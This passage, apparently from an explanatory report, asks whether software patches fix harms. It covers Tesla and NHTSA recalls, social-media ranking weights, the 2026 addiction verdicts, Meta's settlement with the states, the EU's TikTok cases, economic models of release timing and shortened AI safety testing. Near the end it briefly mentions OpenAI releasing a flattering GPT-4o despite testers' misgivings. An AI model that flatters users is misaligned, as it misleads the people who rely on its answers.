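Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, doubts that monitoring can solve the problem, because drivers' minds wander once the car does the steering, and someone can face the road with eyes open while thinking about something else. If Cummings is right, better alerts can reduce the danger but not eliminate it, and reducing it further would require limiting where the system works. According to Tesla's recall report, the steering feature is designed for controlled-access highways, which have no cross traffic, unless the driver is using a separate city-streets feature. Tesla could have prevented the software from starting on other roads, but it chose to add more checks and warnings there instead.

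The 20 crashes NHTSA counted in about four and a half months after the update are not enough to show whether it helped. They amount to between four and five a month, about three quarters below the rate in the agency's review of the year from August 2022, which found 216 crashes in the same categories, or about 18 a month. But the update reached cars gradually, and the 20 include only crashes of updated cars that NHTSA knew about by April. To compare the two periods, the agency would need to know how many miles drivers covered with Autopilot on in each, with the old and the new software.

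It would also need better crash records. NHTSA found that Tesla received data mostly from crashes that set off an air bag or similar device, and air bags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The car also needs a mobile signal and a working antenna after the impact to send the data. In August 2025 the agency began auditing late crash reports from Tesla, which blamed a data-collection problem and said it had fixed it. NHTSA (2025) planned to check whether any earlier incidents were still missing. When a maker repairs its reporting system, the number of known crashes can rise even if the roads are no more dangerous.

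NHTSA also asked why the recall did not include some updates that Tesla sent out after the remedy. These were meant to reduce crashes caused by hydroplaning, in which tyres lose their grip on a film of water, and collisions in high-speed turn lanes. The question repeats the 2021 dispute over which updates count as repairs. The extra updates also make the remedy's effect harder to measure, because they may be the cause if crashes on wet roads become rarer.

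The query still appears to be open in December 2026, more than two and a half years after it began. In August 2024, NHTSA (2024) gave Tesla until 4 September to supply some attachments after technical difficulties, and no public finding seems to have followed.

### Two investigations that NHTSA closed

Actually Smart Summon lets owners move a parked Tesla with a phone app. NHTSA began investigating it in January 2025 after reports of crashes. According to Electrek, the agency's closing document of 3 April 2026 lists 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, among about 2.6 million cars with the feature. Field (2026) also reports, in *NHTSA Closes Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature*, that all the reported crashes involved minor property damage and nobody was hurt.

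Tesla had sent out six updates. One, in February 2025, improved how the cars reacted to moving gates, and another that November added a separate neural network to help detect objects, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). Owners had used the feature millions of times. If that means at least two million, there was less than one incident per 12,000 uses. This rate is rough, but no public figure for the Waymo or Autopilot cases is as useful.

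According to Electrek, NHTSA found that the updates adequately addressed the problem, but the agency stated that closing the investigation was not a finding that no safety defect existed. The total of 159 incidents also doesn't separate those before the updates from those after. Tesla never filed a recall, so owners did not get the formal letter that would have explained the danger. That was a small loss when the danger was a scraped bumper, but if companies came to expect the same treatment for faults that injure people, they could avoid the duty to declare a defect, which NHTSA had insisted on in its 2021 letter.

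The power-steering case involved a more serious hazard. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24001* (2024) cites 115 reports the agency had received of lost steering control in 2023 Model 3 and Model Y cars. Tesla recalled about 376,000 cars and sent them an update. According to Basenor's *NHTSA Closes Tesla Power Steering Probe After OTA Fix*, owners' complaints then fell, and news came in June 2026 that NHTSA had closed its investigation. Basenor sells Tesla accessories, so its account is weaker evidence than a closing document from NHTSA would be.

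Complaints to NHTSA can fall for reasons other than a successful update. Once a recall has made the news, an owner whose steering fails may take the car to Tesla without reporting the failure to the agency. Cars with the weakest parts may also have failed and been repaired before the update arrived. Still, drivers notice when the wheel suddenly becomes hard to turn, and they can report it directly to NHTSA. If the update had done nothing, many of them would probably have kept complaining.

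### Why some repairs are easier to judge

The power-steering update had to make a machine work as its maker had always intended. Tesla's Autopilot update had to change what drivers do, and drivers can respond to a new control by covering the camera or leaving a setting off. Patching one decision in Waymo's software could not guarantee that its cars would stop for school buses, even though the fault was in the machine and should have been easier to repair. Stopping also depended on remote assistants, and the software had to recognise buses in all kinds of traffic.

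It also helps if everyone agrees on what to count. It is clear whether a car has passed a stopped school bus, and a driver can tell when the power steering has failed. A driver's attention is harder to observe. Crashes are a poor measure of it, because an inattentive driver usually gets home safely and a careful one may still be hit.

The source of the data matters as much as the measure. In Austin, the district could challenge Waymo's assurance within two weeks because Waymo did not control the camera programme. NHTSA had only a media report of one incident when it opened its investigation. With Autopilot, the agency relied heavily on logs and videos from Tesla. But outside records have their own bias. A city with a camera on every bus will report more violations than one without, and publicity may lead people to report incidents they would once have ignored. Reports can therefore rise after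 a patch because monitoring has increased.

NHTSA may have closed the Smart Summon case because nobody was injured and an agency with a backlog has reason to spend its time elsewhere. Closing a case is partly a judgement about priorities, so it is weaker evidence that a repair worked than a measured fall in harm would be. Likewise, opening a recall query is weaker evidence that a repair failed than a finding would be. These four cases also became public because something went wrong badly enough for NHTSA to investigate. They cannot show what share of all vehicle patches work, since NHTSA may never investigate a patch that succeeds.

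NHTSA could learn more from future patches by requiring a maker that files a recall to state what it will measure, over what period, and what result would mean that the repair had failed. Waymo could have reported how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed. Tesla could have reported how often drivers ignored warnings per thousand miles on Autopilot, before and after the update, and how many drivers had turned on the optional settings. NHTSA would still have to check those figures against outside records such as Austin's, but it could begin within weeks of a patch, while the cars were still running the patched software.

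## Fault or design? Harms from recommender systems

Waymo never meant its cars to pass stopped school buses, so nobody disputed that the software had gone wrong. A social media feed that keeps a fourteen-year-old watching videos until two in the morning may be working as its engineers intended. If the child suffers for it, critics say the danger lies in the design, so there is no bug to find. Companies have nonetheless spent years adjusting their feeds after complaints, and some adjustments measurably reduced a harm. How much such adjustments can do depends on how a feed chooses what to show.

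### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app such as Instagram or TikTok, its recommender system collects a large number of posts that it could show. For each one, a learned model predicts how likely this user is to like it or comment on it, and how long the user will watch. The company gives each prediction a weight, a number that reflects how much it values that action. The software multiplies each prediction by its weight and adds up the results:

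score = (like weight × chance of a like) + (comment weight × chance of a comment) + (time weight × expected seconds of viewing)

Twitter, now X, published part of its ranking code in 2023. The system scored each post by weighting the predicted chances that the user would respond in various ways, and put the posts with the highest scores at the top. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then responded to 75. A report had a weight of −369.

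People choose how much weight a recommender system gives to each prediction its trained model makes. A company can therefore say who decided that a reply was worth 27 likes, and why. It usually cannot do this for the billions of numbers inside a language model, which are set by training.

Suppose a feed can rank a friend's holiday photo and an angry political post using either of two sets of weights. In the first, a like counts 1, a comment 30 and each second of viewing 0.01. In the second, a like and a comment each count 1, and each second of viewing counts 0.001.

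| | Holiday photo | Angry political post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Expected viewing time | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Score, first weights | 0.20 + 0.60 + 0.10 = 0.90 | 0.05 + 3.00 + 0.40 = 3.45 |
| Score, second weights | 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.23 | 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.04 = 0.19 |

The new weights put the photo ahead, and the company changed only two numbers, without retraining anything. But suppose the user is a teenager who worries about her weight, and the feed could also show her a crash-diet video. She has a 0.30 chance of liking it and a 0.02 chance of commenting, and would watch for 30 seconds. The video scores 1.20 under the first weights and 0.35 under the second, so the change that demoted the political quarrel also moved the diet video from second place to first.

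The company could train a classifier to recognise diet videos and subtract points from them, but that would address only that subject. It could also ask users whether a post was worth their time, train a model to predict their answers and give that prediction most of the weight. This is closer to redesign because it changes what the feed is optimised for. Neither change would affect infinite scroll, autoplay or notifications, which are not part of the ranking formula.

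### Facebook and YouTube adjust their rankings

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family, and said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) described internal documents about the change. Facebook's points system gave a like 1 point, an emoji reaction 5 and a significant comment 30.

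Facebook's ranking rewarded posts that drew comments, as angry posts do, and publishers and political parties adapted. Facebook's data scientists wrote that "Our approach has had unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", and they found misinformation and violent material unusually common among reshared posts. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but it does not address the data scientists' narrower finding about what the ranking rewarded.

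The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes when ranking posts. An employee warned early on that this could favour controversial posts. By 2019 data scientists had confirmed that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook lowered the angry reaction's weight in stages and set it to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active on the site as before.

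In the other repair, made in spring 2020, Facebook stopped boosting political and health posts that it expected to spread through long chains of resharing. According to an internal note reported by Hagey and Horwitz, Zuckerberg would not extend this to other subjects if it materially reduced the interactions Facebook was trying to increase. In August 2021 the company did announce that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

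The angry-face weight behaved much like a bug. Facebook took three years to remove it, but could do so without giving up anything it measured. The reshare boost was harder to give up because it served the company's goal. A company has a strong reason to resist a patch when reducing the harm also reduces what it is trying to maximise, but little reason when the harm is only a by-product.

YouTube's best-known change fell between the two. In January 2019 it began recommending fewer "borderline" videos, which came close to breaking its rules, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways, such as those promoting phony miracle cures. The videos stayed on the site. Human evaluators judged a sample, and YouTube trained software on their judgements to find similar videos. In December 2019 the company reported that more than 30 changes had led to an average 70% drop in the time Americans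 spent watching this material through recommendations of channels they did not subscribe to.

YouTube chose which videos counted and published a percentage without the hours it was based on. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the change independently in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*. They collected recommendations from more than a thousand popular channels over 15 months and used their own classifier to identify conspiracy theories. They found that such recommendations had become about 40% less common since YouTube's announcement. The two figures measure different things, and the researchers did not see real users' personalised recommendations, but both figures suggest a substantial fall. After the change, YouTube still aimed to hold people's attention, but used different videos to do so.

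### Experiments from outside

Companies often say that users can correct their own feeds. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, tested this on YouTube in *Does This Button Work?* (2022), using data from 22,722 volunteers. They had installed Mozilla's browser extension, which added a button for rejecting a video. Pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback for some volunteers, chosen at random, and nothing for a control group. Mozilla then compared how often YouTube later recommended videos similar to the ones each group had rejected.

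"Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of the unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%. The "dislike" button prevented 12%, and "not interested" prevented 11%. YouTube replied that its controls deliberately do not block whole topics or viewpoints, because that could create echo chambers. That aim is reasonable, but a person who presses "not interested" on a video of a car crash probably expects to see fewer crash videos.

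Ranking by engagement can also give people posts they do not want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's ranked timeline with a chronological one. In February 2023 they showed about 800 users posts from both versions of their own timelines. Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological timeline, and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 38%. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political posts.

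The researchers also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell, but posts from the other side made up a smaller share of what users saw. Someone still has to decide whether to accept that trade-off.

Changing a feed does not always change its users' attitudes. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), working with Meta, moved a random sample of Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms but became no less polarised. They also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Bagchi and colleagues later pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual ranking during the study, so the chronological feed was partly being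 compared with one the company had already patched.

More recent experiments have found effects on attitudes. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built a browser extension that re-ranked people's X feeds as they loaded, without X's cooperation. A language model identified posts expressing hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them up or down. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* followed 1,256 Americans for ten days during the 2024 presidential campaign. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw fewer of these posts became about two points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more became about two points colder. The researchers compare this to about three years of normal change in the United States. It is less clear whether the effect lasts.

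Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found an effect that a company might not reverse by restoring an old ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they assigned nearly 5,000 US users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved towards more conservative positions on some current issues. People who switched the other way did not move back. One likely reason is that the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after the ranking was off.

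These experiments concern adults and politics. They show that ranking can change what people see and, in some conditions, what they think, but they provide little direct evidence about whether a feed makes a teenager depressed. US courts took up that question in 2026.

### The Los Angeles verdict

A woman known in court as Kaley, who was 20 at the time of the trial, sued over harm she said Instagram and YouTube did to her as a child. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post. Kaley's lawyers therefore focused on features such as autoplay, which they argued led to longer and less intentional use, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

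On 25 March 2026 the jury found that negligence by Meta and by Google, which owns YouTube, had been a substantial factor in harming her. It faulted the design of the companies' apps and their failure to warn of the dangers. CGTN (2026) reported damages of $6 million, half of them punitive, with Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. A jury in New Mexico had returned a verdict the day before, and campaigners quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) described the two verdicts together as the end of an era.

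The judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused both companies a new trial in June, and they appealed in July. The appeals do not seem to have been decided by December. YouTube had also argued at trial that it is a video service, not social media.

The appeals matter because the distinction between design and content is open to challenge. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that the plaintiffs' lawyers gutted Section 230 without a repeal by relabelling editorial decisions about other people's posts as product defects. The argument has some force, because the effect of infinite scroll depends on how interesting the posts are, and setting a ranking weight is a judgement about which posts deserve to be seen. It is weaker for a notification sent during a maths lesson or a video that starts automatically, because a company can turn those off without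 favouring or suppressing anyone's speech.

No second Los Angeles jury has yet decided the matter. Another trial, over two teenagers' claims, was due to examine endless scrolling and Snapstreaks, Snapchat's count of the consecutive days on which two friends have exchanged messages (CBS News, *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*, 2026). Meta settled on 30 October, during jury selection (Law360, *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial*), and Snap settled on 2 November (Reuters, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, and TikTok had also settled (CBS News, *Snap reaches settlement in social media addiction lawsuit ahead of trial*, 2026), so none of the four companies had to explain its designs to that jury.

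Stocktonia reported that more than 1,000 lawsuits by school districts were still pending in late August and that one Kentucky district had settled with Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google for $27 million.

### Causation, choice and safety tools

The companies' best defence is to dispute causation. Meta told the Los Angeles jury that Kaley's difficulties had other causes in her life, including a turbulent home. Research on young people in general gives the company some support. Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. Scientific American cites evidence that moderate users of social media score higher on well-being than non-users, and other research that finds an addictive effect roughly like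 that of gambling.

A small average effect is compatible with serious harm to a few people. If a feature badly hurts one teenager in 200 and mildly pleases the rest, a survey might find no overall harm, or even a benefit. Such surveys also usually measure hours of use, which provide little evidence about whether autoplay in particular did damage. But for the same reason, the research cannot show that autoplay hurt a particular person. The jury only had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor, which allows for other causes, and it had to decide this from the evidence about one person.

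Companies also argue that people use their products because they enjoy them. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested this in an experiment with about 2,000 American adults. The experiment paid some participants to cut down for a few weeks and gave some a tool for setting their own daily limits. People with the tool reduced their use by about 16%, although they didn't have to set a limit. Using an economic model fitted to the results, the paper estimates that self-control problems caused 31% of social media use. On that estimate, the companies' argument holds for most use but not for almost a third of it. The figure for teenagers could differ.

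The platforms have added many protective features. In 2024 Instagram introduced Teen Accounts, which are private by default, mute notifications at night and remind users to leave the app after an hour. Meta (2026) said that its later settlement with the states built on such efforts. But a former Meta engineer, Arturo Béjar, worked with academics and campaign groups to test 47 of Instagram's teen safety tools for *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025). They judged that 8 worked as advertised, 9 worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer existed. Meta said that the report misrepresented its tools and how families use them. The testers were critics of the company and some of their ratings involved judgement, but anyone with a test account could repeat many of their checks.

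TikTok's own figures are more damaging. In 2023 it set a default limit of 60 minutes a day for users under 18, which older teenagers could bypass by entering a code themselves. In October 2024, NPR reported on documents from a lawsuit by Kentucky's attorney general. They showed that in TikTok's tests, the limit cut teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107. One project manager had written that the goal was not to reduce time spent. TikTok said that the complaint took outdated documents out of context. Even so, a 1.4% drop is what one would expect from a safety feature that TikTok designed not to interfere with the product's aim.

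### What Meta agreed to change

The settlement that Meta reached with almost every US state on 26 August 2026 uses many of the same tools but gives Meta and its young users less freedom to set them aside. The states had sued in 2023, alleging that Meta had designed features that drove compulsive use and had misled the public about the risks. When they settled, a trial of four states' claims (California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey) was in its second week, according to Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General Over Alleged Harms* (2026). PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* reported that the court entered the judgment on the day of the settlement and that it took effect the next day.

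*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the terms. Users under 18 get two hours a day by default and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either limit. Meta must block notifications at night and during school hours by default, stop showing teenagers the number of likes, and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It must answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor with wide access to information can take concerns straight to the attorneys general, so Meta alone does not decide whether its repairs have worked. According to Stocktonia, Bonta said his office would seek to hold Meta in contempt of court if the company failed to comply.

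*Attorney General Dan Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement Forcing Meta to Redesign Instagram* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026) calls this a redesign, which is partly right. A time limit that teenagers cannot lift works directly against the goal of longer viewing, as TikTok's reminder did not. But within the two hours, the feed can still rank posts by predicted engagement, and the diet video in the example above would still come first. Teenagers have to opt in to a feed without personalisation. California's list of changes does not include any to infinite scroll or autoplay, which the Los Angeles jury had considered, and the time limits do not protect adults.

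The Daily Journal's *Meta reaches 17b settlement over youth mental health harms* reports that Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in the states' case, largely supported the agreement but worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents cannot or will not supervise them. The default may be stricter than intended for a teenager with no attentive parent, because nobody will lift it. Teenagers who lie about their age may avoid it, unless Meta's promised age checks detect the lie.

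Meta's payments also depend partly on its rivals. California put the maximum at $17 billion over ten years, while AP (2026) put it at $18 billion. Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states* reported that about 30% of the money is due only if TikTok and YouTube adopt the same measures and make similar payments. If they agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit also drops to one hour. Meta argues that teenagers who meet a limit on one app simply move to another. That is a fair point and a reason to regulate design across an industry instead of one defendant at a time. Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the extra payments would ever come due.

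The trial also exposed a tension between liability and learning. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified about documents showing that Meta's lawyers had changed an internal report on teen safety. He denied a cover-up and said, "I'm not trying to encourage my team to hide anything," according to Fox 10 Phoenix's *Meta agrees to settle social media addiction case for up to $16.8B*. Whatever the lawyers' reasons, researchers who fear a lawsuit may become as guarded as engineers who fear blame. Yet Meta had not volunteered such documents, so the public learned of them largely through leaks and lawsuits.

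### Europe and TikTok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for failing to do so, without having to prove that its app injured a particular child.

In April 2024 TikTok launched a lighter version of its app, TikTok Lite, in France and Spain. Adult users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. TikTok had not given the Commission the risk assessment that the law requires before a launch of this kind. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later. It also promised to withdraw the scheme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would get round the withdrawal,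 and the Commission made that promise binding on 5 August.

TikTok could have patched the scheme by capping the points or checking ages more strictly. But the Commission objected to paying people to keep watching, and a cap would only have reduced the payments. Withdrawing the scheme was also easy, since it was a few months old at most and the app worked without it.

The main TikTok app is a much harder case. The Commission opened an investigation in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding, on 6 February 2026, that the app's addictive design broke the law, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender system. It also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were too easy to dismiss and that its parental controls required too much time and skill from parents. The Commission thought TikTok would need to change the basic design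 of its service, for example by switching off infinite scroll over time, introducing effective breaks and adapting the recommender system.

TikTok called this description of its platform "categorically false" and said it would challenge the findings. After a preliminary finding, a company can reply and offer changes of its own before any decision or fine. If TikTok offers another screen-time tool, the Commission could ask how many minutes it cuts from the average teenager's daily use, the same measure that came out in the Kentucky lawsuit.

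## Does being able to patch later make companies release sooner?

Critics of patching suspect that companies often rush releases, as TikTok did with TikTok Lite, because they have less reason to take care before release if they can patch later and seldom pay for harm. Economists have studied this incentive in ordinary software for more than twenty years, and their models partly support this suspicion.

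### One patch, many copies

A carmaker has to pay for every faulty part it replaces, but a software company pays engineers to write a patch once and can then copy it at almost no cost. A patch that costs $1 million to write works out to $100 per customer for a company with 10,000 customers and ten cents for a company with 10 million.

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, modelled a firm that weighs releasing a buggy product early against the investment needed to fix it afterwards. They found that a larger market gives the firm more reason to release early with more bugs and patch them later, whereas for physical goods market size makes no difference to quality.

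They also concluded that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. This is probably because a monopolist charges a high price and so sells fewer copies than would be ideal. With fewer customers to share the cost of patching, it relies more on fixing bugs before release, and customers wait longer for a product they would have found useful even with more bugs.

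Whether this conclusion applies to AI harms depends on whose losses the calculation includes. August and Niculescu (2013) write in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* that sales in the 2006 model depend on the release date and the amount of patching. Someone who buys a word processor that crashes can stop buying from that company. But a pedestrian hit by a car running unfinished software may never have been a customer, so the injury may not affect sales. Any estimate of the best release date that leaves out such injuries will be too early.

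Competition leads to earlier releases. In an earlier version of the model, *Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), when two firms compete, the one with the more valuable product always enters the market sooner than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it earlier and get better support afterwards.

### A worked release date

An invented example shows how faster patching can leave the total harm unchanged. Suppose a firm loses *d* = $5 million for each month it delays a release. If the firm did no testing, its product would do *H* = $40 million of harm a month until it was patched *T* months after release. Testing for *t* months multiplies the number of faults, and so the harm, by e^(−*at*). With *a* = 0.5, each month of testing removes about 39% of the remaining faults. August and Niculescu similarly assume, as is common in research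 on software reliability, that people find bugs at a rate proportional to the number left.

The firm bears a share *s* of the harm, through compensation or lost customers, for instance. Its total cost is therefore:

cost = *d* × *t* + *s* × *H* × *T* × e^(−*at*)

More testing raises the first term and lowers the second. The firm should stop when the cost of a little more delay equals the harm it would save itself, which is when *d* = *s* × *a* × *H* × *T* × e^(−*at*). Rearranging gives the best release date for the firm:

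*t* = (1/*a*) × ln(*s* × *a* × *H* × *T* / *d*)

At that date the total harm, *H* × *T* × e^(−*at*), comes to *d*/(*s* × *a*). The time to patch, *T*, has dropped out.

| Time to patch | Share of harm the firm bears | Testing before release | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | All | 7.7 months | $10 million |
| 1 month | All | 2.8 months | $10 million |
| 12 months | A quarter | 5.0 months | $40 million |
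| 1 month | A quarter | None | $40 million |
| Half a month | A quarter | None | $20 million |

When a firm bears all the harm it causes, cutting the time to patch from a year to a month leads it to release about five months earlier, and the harm stays at $10 million. If the firm kept its original release date, faster patching would reduce the harm to about $0.8 million. But keeping that date would cost the firm about $25 million in delay to prevent about $9 million of harm, so releasing early is reasonable for a firm that pays for all the harm. A firm that bears only a quarter of the harm causes four times as much, or $40 million, of which other people bear $30 million.

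The result no longer holds once the firm releases immediately, because it has no testing left to cut. Faster patching then does reduce harm, as the last row of the table shows. A firm that bears all the harm releases immediately only when it can patch within about a week. With a legal minimum for testing, faster patching would reduce harm at any patching speed, because a firm held to that minimum could not respond by testing less.

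### What waiting costs

Delay also costs the people who would have used the product. Suppose each month of delay costs society $10 million, half borne by the firm and half by users. By the same calculation, society would do best if the firm released the product when $20 million of harm remained. A firm that bears all the harm would test until only $10 million remained, which is too long, while a firm that bears a quarter of it would release with $40 million remaining, which is too early. In general, a firm releases too early if its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the cost of delay. The monopolist that Arora and colleagues describe may therefore release too late, even if critics are right that a company that rarely compensates anyone releases too early.

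Delaying a release can lead to deaths. If driverless cars injure fewer pedestrians than human drivers, as Waymo says its cars do, a defender of early release can fairly ask critics to count the injuries that delaying a sound version would allow.

But adding everything up in dollars hides who gains and who loses. Getting a chatbot a month earlier might be worth a few dollars to each of a hundred million people, and that total could outweigh several deaths. Many people would reject such a trade, especially if those who died had not accepted the risk. The company also usually supplies the estimate of what delay would cost, and it benefits if that estimate is high.

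### Patches that come late or never

In the example, the time to patch is fixed, but in practice the company partly chooses it. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) modelled a vendor that has learned of a security flaw and found that it typically releases the patch later than is best for society. A company that bears little of the harm has little reason to hurry to fix flaws, either before or after release.

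Some faults never get a patch. If a company finds 100 security flaws and fixes 60 before release, it knowingly ships the other 40. In *After Cheap Discovery*, Sistany (2026) argues that engineers tend to make the easier repairs first, so the remaining flaws are more likely to be mistakes in the product's basic structure, which are hard to fix and often useful to attackers. Newer flaws then take priority, and engineers rarely return to the postponed ones. Sistany expects the backlog to grow because AI has made flaws much easier to find, while testing a repair and delivering it to every supported version remains slow.

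No software vendor publishes the share of known flaws it fixes before a release, so the size of this problem is unknown. Sistany proposes that buyers ask for that figure and for a description of how the vendor looked for flaws, because a vendor could otherwise improve its percentage by searching less thoroughly. Buyers could usefully ask AI companies the same question, since OpenAI released its flattering version of GPT-4o despite testers' misgivings.

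*Postrelease Testing And Software Release Policy For Enterprise-level Systems* (Jiang, Sarkar and Jacob, 2012) compares a company that stops testing at release with one that continues. The second company's software has more undetected bugs at release but fails less often in use, presumably because testers find many of the bugs before customers run into them. This works only if the company keeps paying testers once the product is earning money.

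Bug bounties may also lead companies to release sooner. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of vulnerabilities*, modelled a race between hackers who would report a severe flaw and hackers who would exploit it. A bounty makes it more likely that a hacker who would report the flaw finds it first, so the vendor gains less from further testing and releases sooner. Gal-Or and colleagues caution that this may not happen in practice if the vendor cannot check reports and deliver repairs quickly. In the model, the vendor also tests for longer when a breach would cost it more, as in the worked example.

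*Patching the Cloud* finds that a company that hosts its software, as chatbot makers do, maximizes its profit by releasing earlier, with more defects, and patching a smaller proportion of them than a company whose customers run their own copies. The host also makes a larger profit. From the worked example, we would expect the host to take more care, because it bears more of the cost of defects. One possible explanation is that delay also costs it more, which in the example would increase harm if *d* rose faster than *s*. Making a company pay for more of the harm may therefore not be enough if the same business model also makes early release more profitable. In some cases in the model, however, the host still leaves fewer defects than would be best for society.

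### Liability compared with patches

If companies release too early because others bear the harm, one possible remedy is to make them liable for it. Kim and others compared liability with patch release in a 2011 model of a software monopolist, which Gal-Or and colleagues discuss. In the model, whether liability improved security depended heavily on how losses varied among customers. Patches could improve security whatever the pattern of losses, as long as they were cheap to install or cheap to develop. This gives some support to fast repair, because chatbot users don't have to install anything.

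According to *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, liability for losses can also lead a vendor to raise its price so that fewer people use the product and fewer can claim. The paper recommends security standards instead where attackers seldom exploit a flaw before a patch exists, because vendors in that situation have too little incentive to make their software secure. Where such attacks are more common, it recommends that vendors share customers' patching costs.

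Both analyses concern software security, and a remedy that works for stolen data may work poorly for physical injury. Whether courts make AI companies pay is also a separate question from what would happen if they did.

### What happened when software sped up

Mozilla moved its Firefox browser to shorter release cycles in 2011. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* compares versions from before and after the change. Users did not experience significantly more bugs after release, and developers fixed bugs faster, but the browser crashed sooner after people started using it. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) cites an analysis of 50 popular games on Steam, an online games store, in which games with rapid release cycles had a higher proportion of urgent patches.

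Neither comparison isolates the effect of being able to patch, because the slower projects could patch too. The Firefox result shows that a shorter testing period does not always mean more bugs for users. It is weaker evidence about products that can injure people, because the number of bugs could stay the same even if one of them could now kill someone.

### Testing before AI releases

The most specific evidence of shortened AI testing concerns OpenAI. In April 2025 eight people, either OpenAI staff or outside testers, said they had been given "just days" to evaluate new models, work they said would normally take several months (TechBriefly, 2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4, an earlier model, and discovered concerning capabilities only after two months. A second TechBriefly report (2025) said testers had less than a week with o3, then OpenAI's forthcoming model. Johannes Heidecke,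 OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are".

A shorter testing period can result from better tests or greater haste. In the worked example, one firm bears all the harm and patches within a month. If that firm doubles the rate at which testing removes faults, its best testing period falls from 2.8 months to 2.1 and the harm halves to $5 million. If a rival doubles the cost of delay instead, the period falls to 1.4 months and the harm doubles to $20 million. OpenAI's later method of replaying users' conversations with a new model is a better test, because it can expose faults quickly. The GPT-4 experience is still a reason for concern, because a week of the same tests would have missed faults that took two months to find.

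These accounts also do not show that the ability to patch caused the shorter tests, because competition alone could have caused them. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it cannot patch the model for everyone. If the ability to patch makes companies hurry, we would expect them to test these models for longer than comparable models that they host themselves. Comparing the testing times would help to settle the question.

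Outside testers still had little time in 2026. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported in July that their difficulties included short testing windows and that they depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. Testers who rely on a company's goodwill for access to its next model are poorly placed to demand more time. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). That finding is about safety commitments in general, so it is only indirect evidence about testing time.

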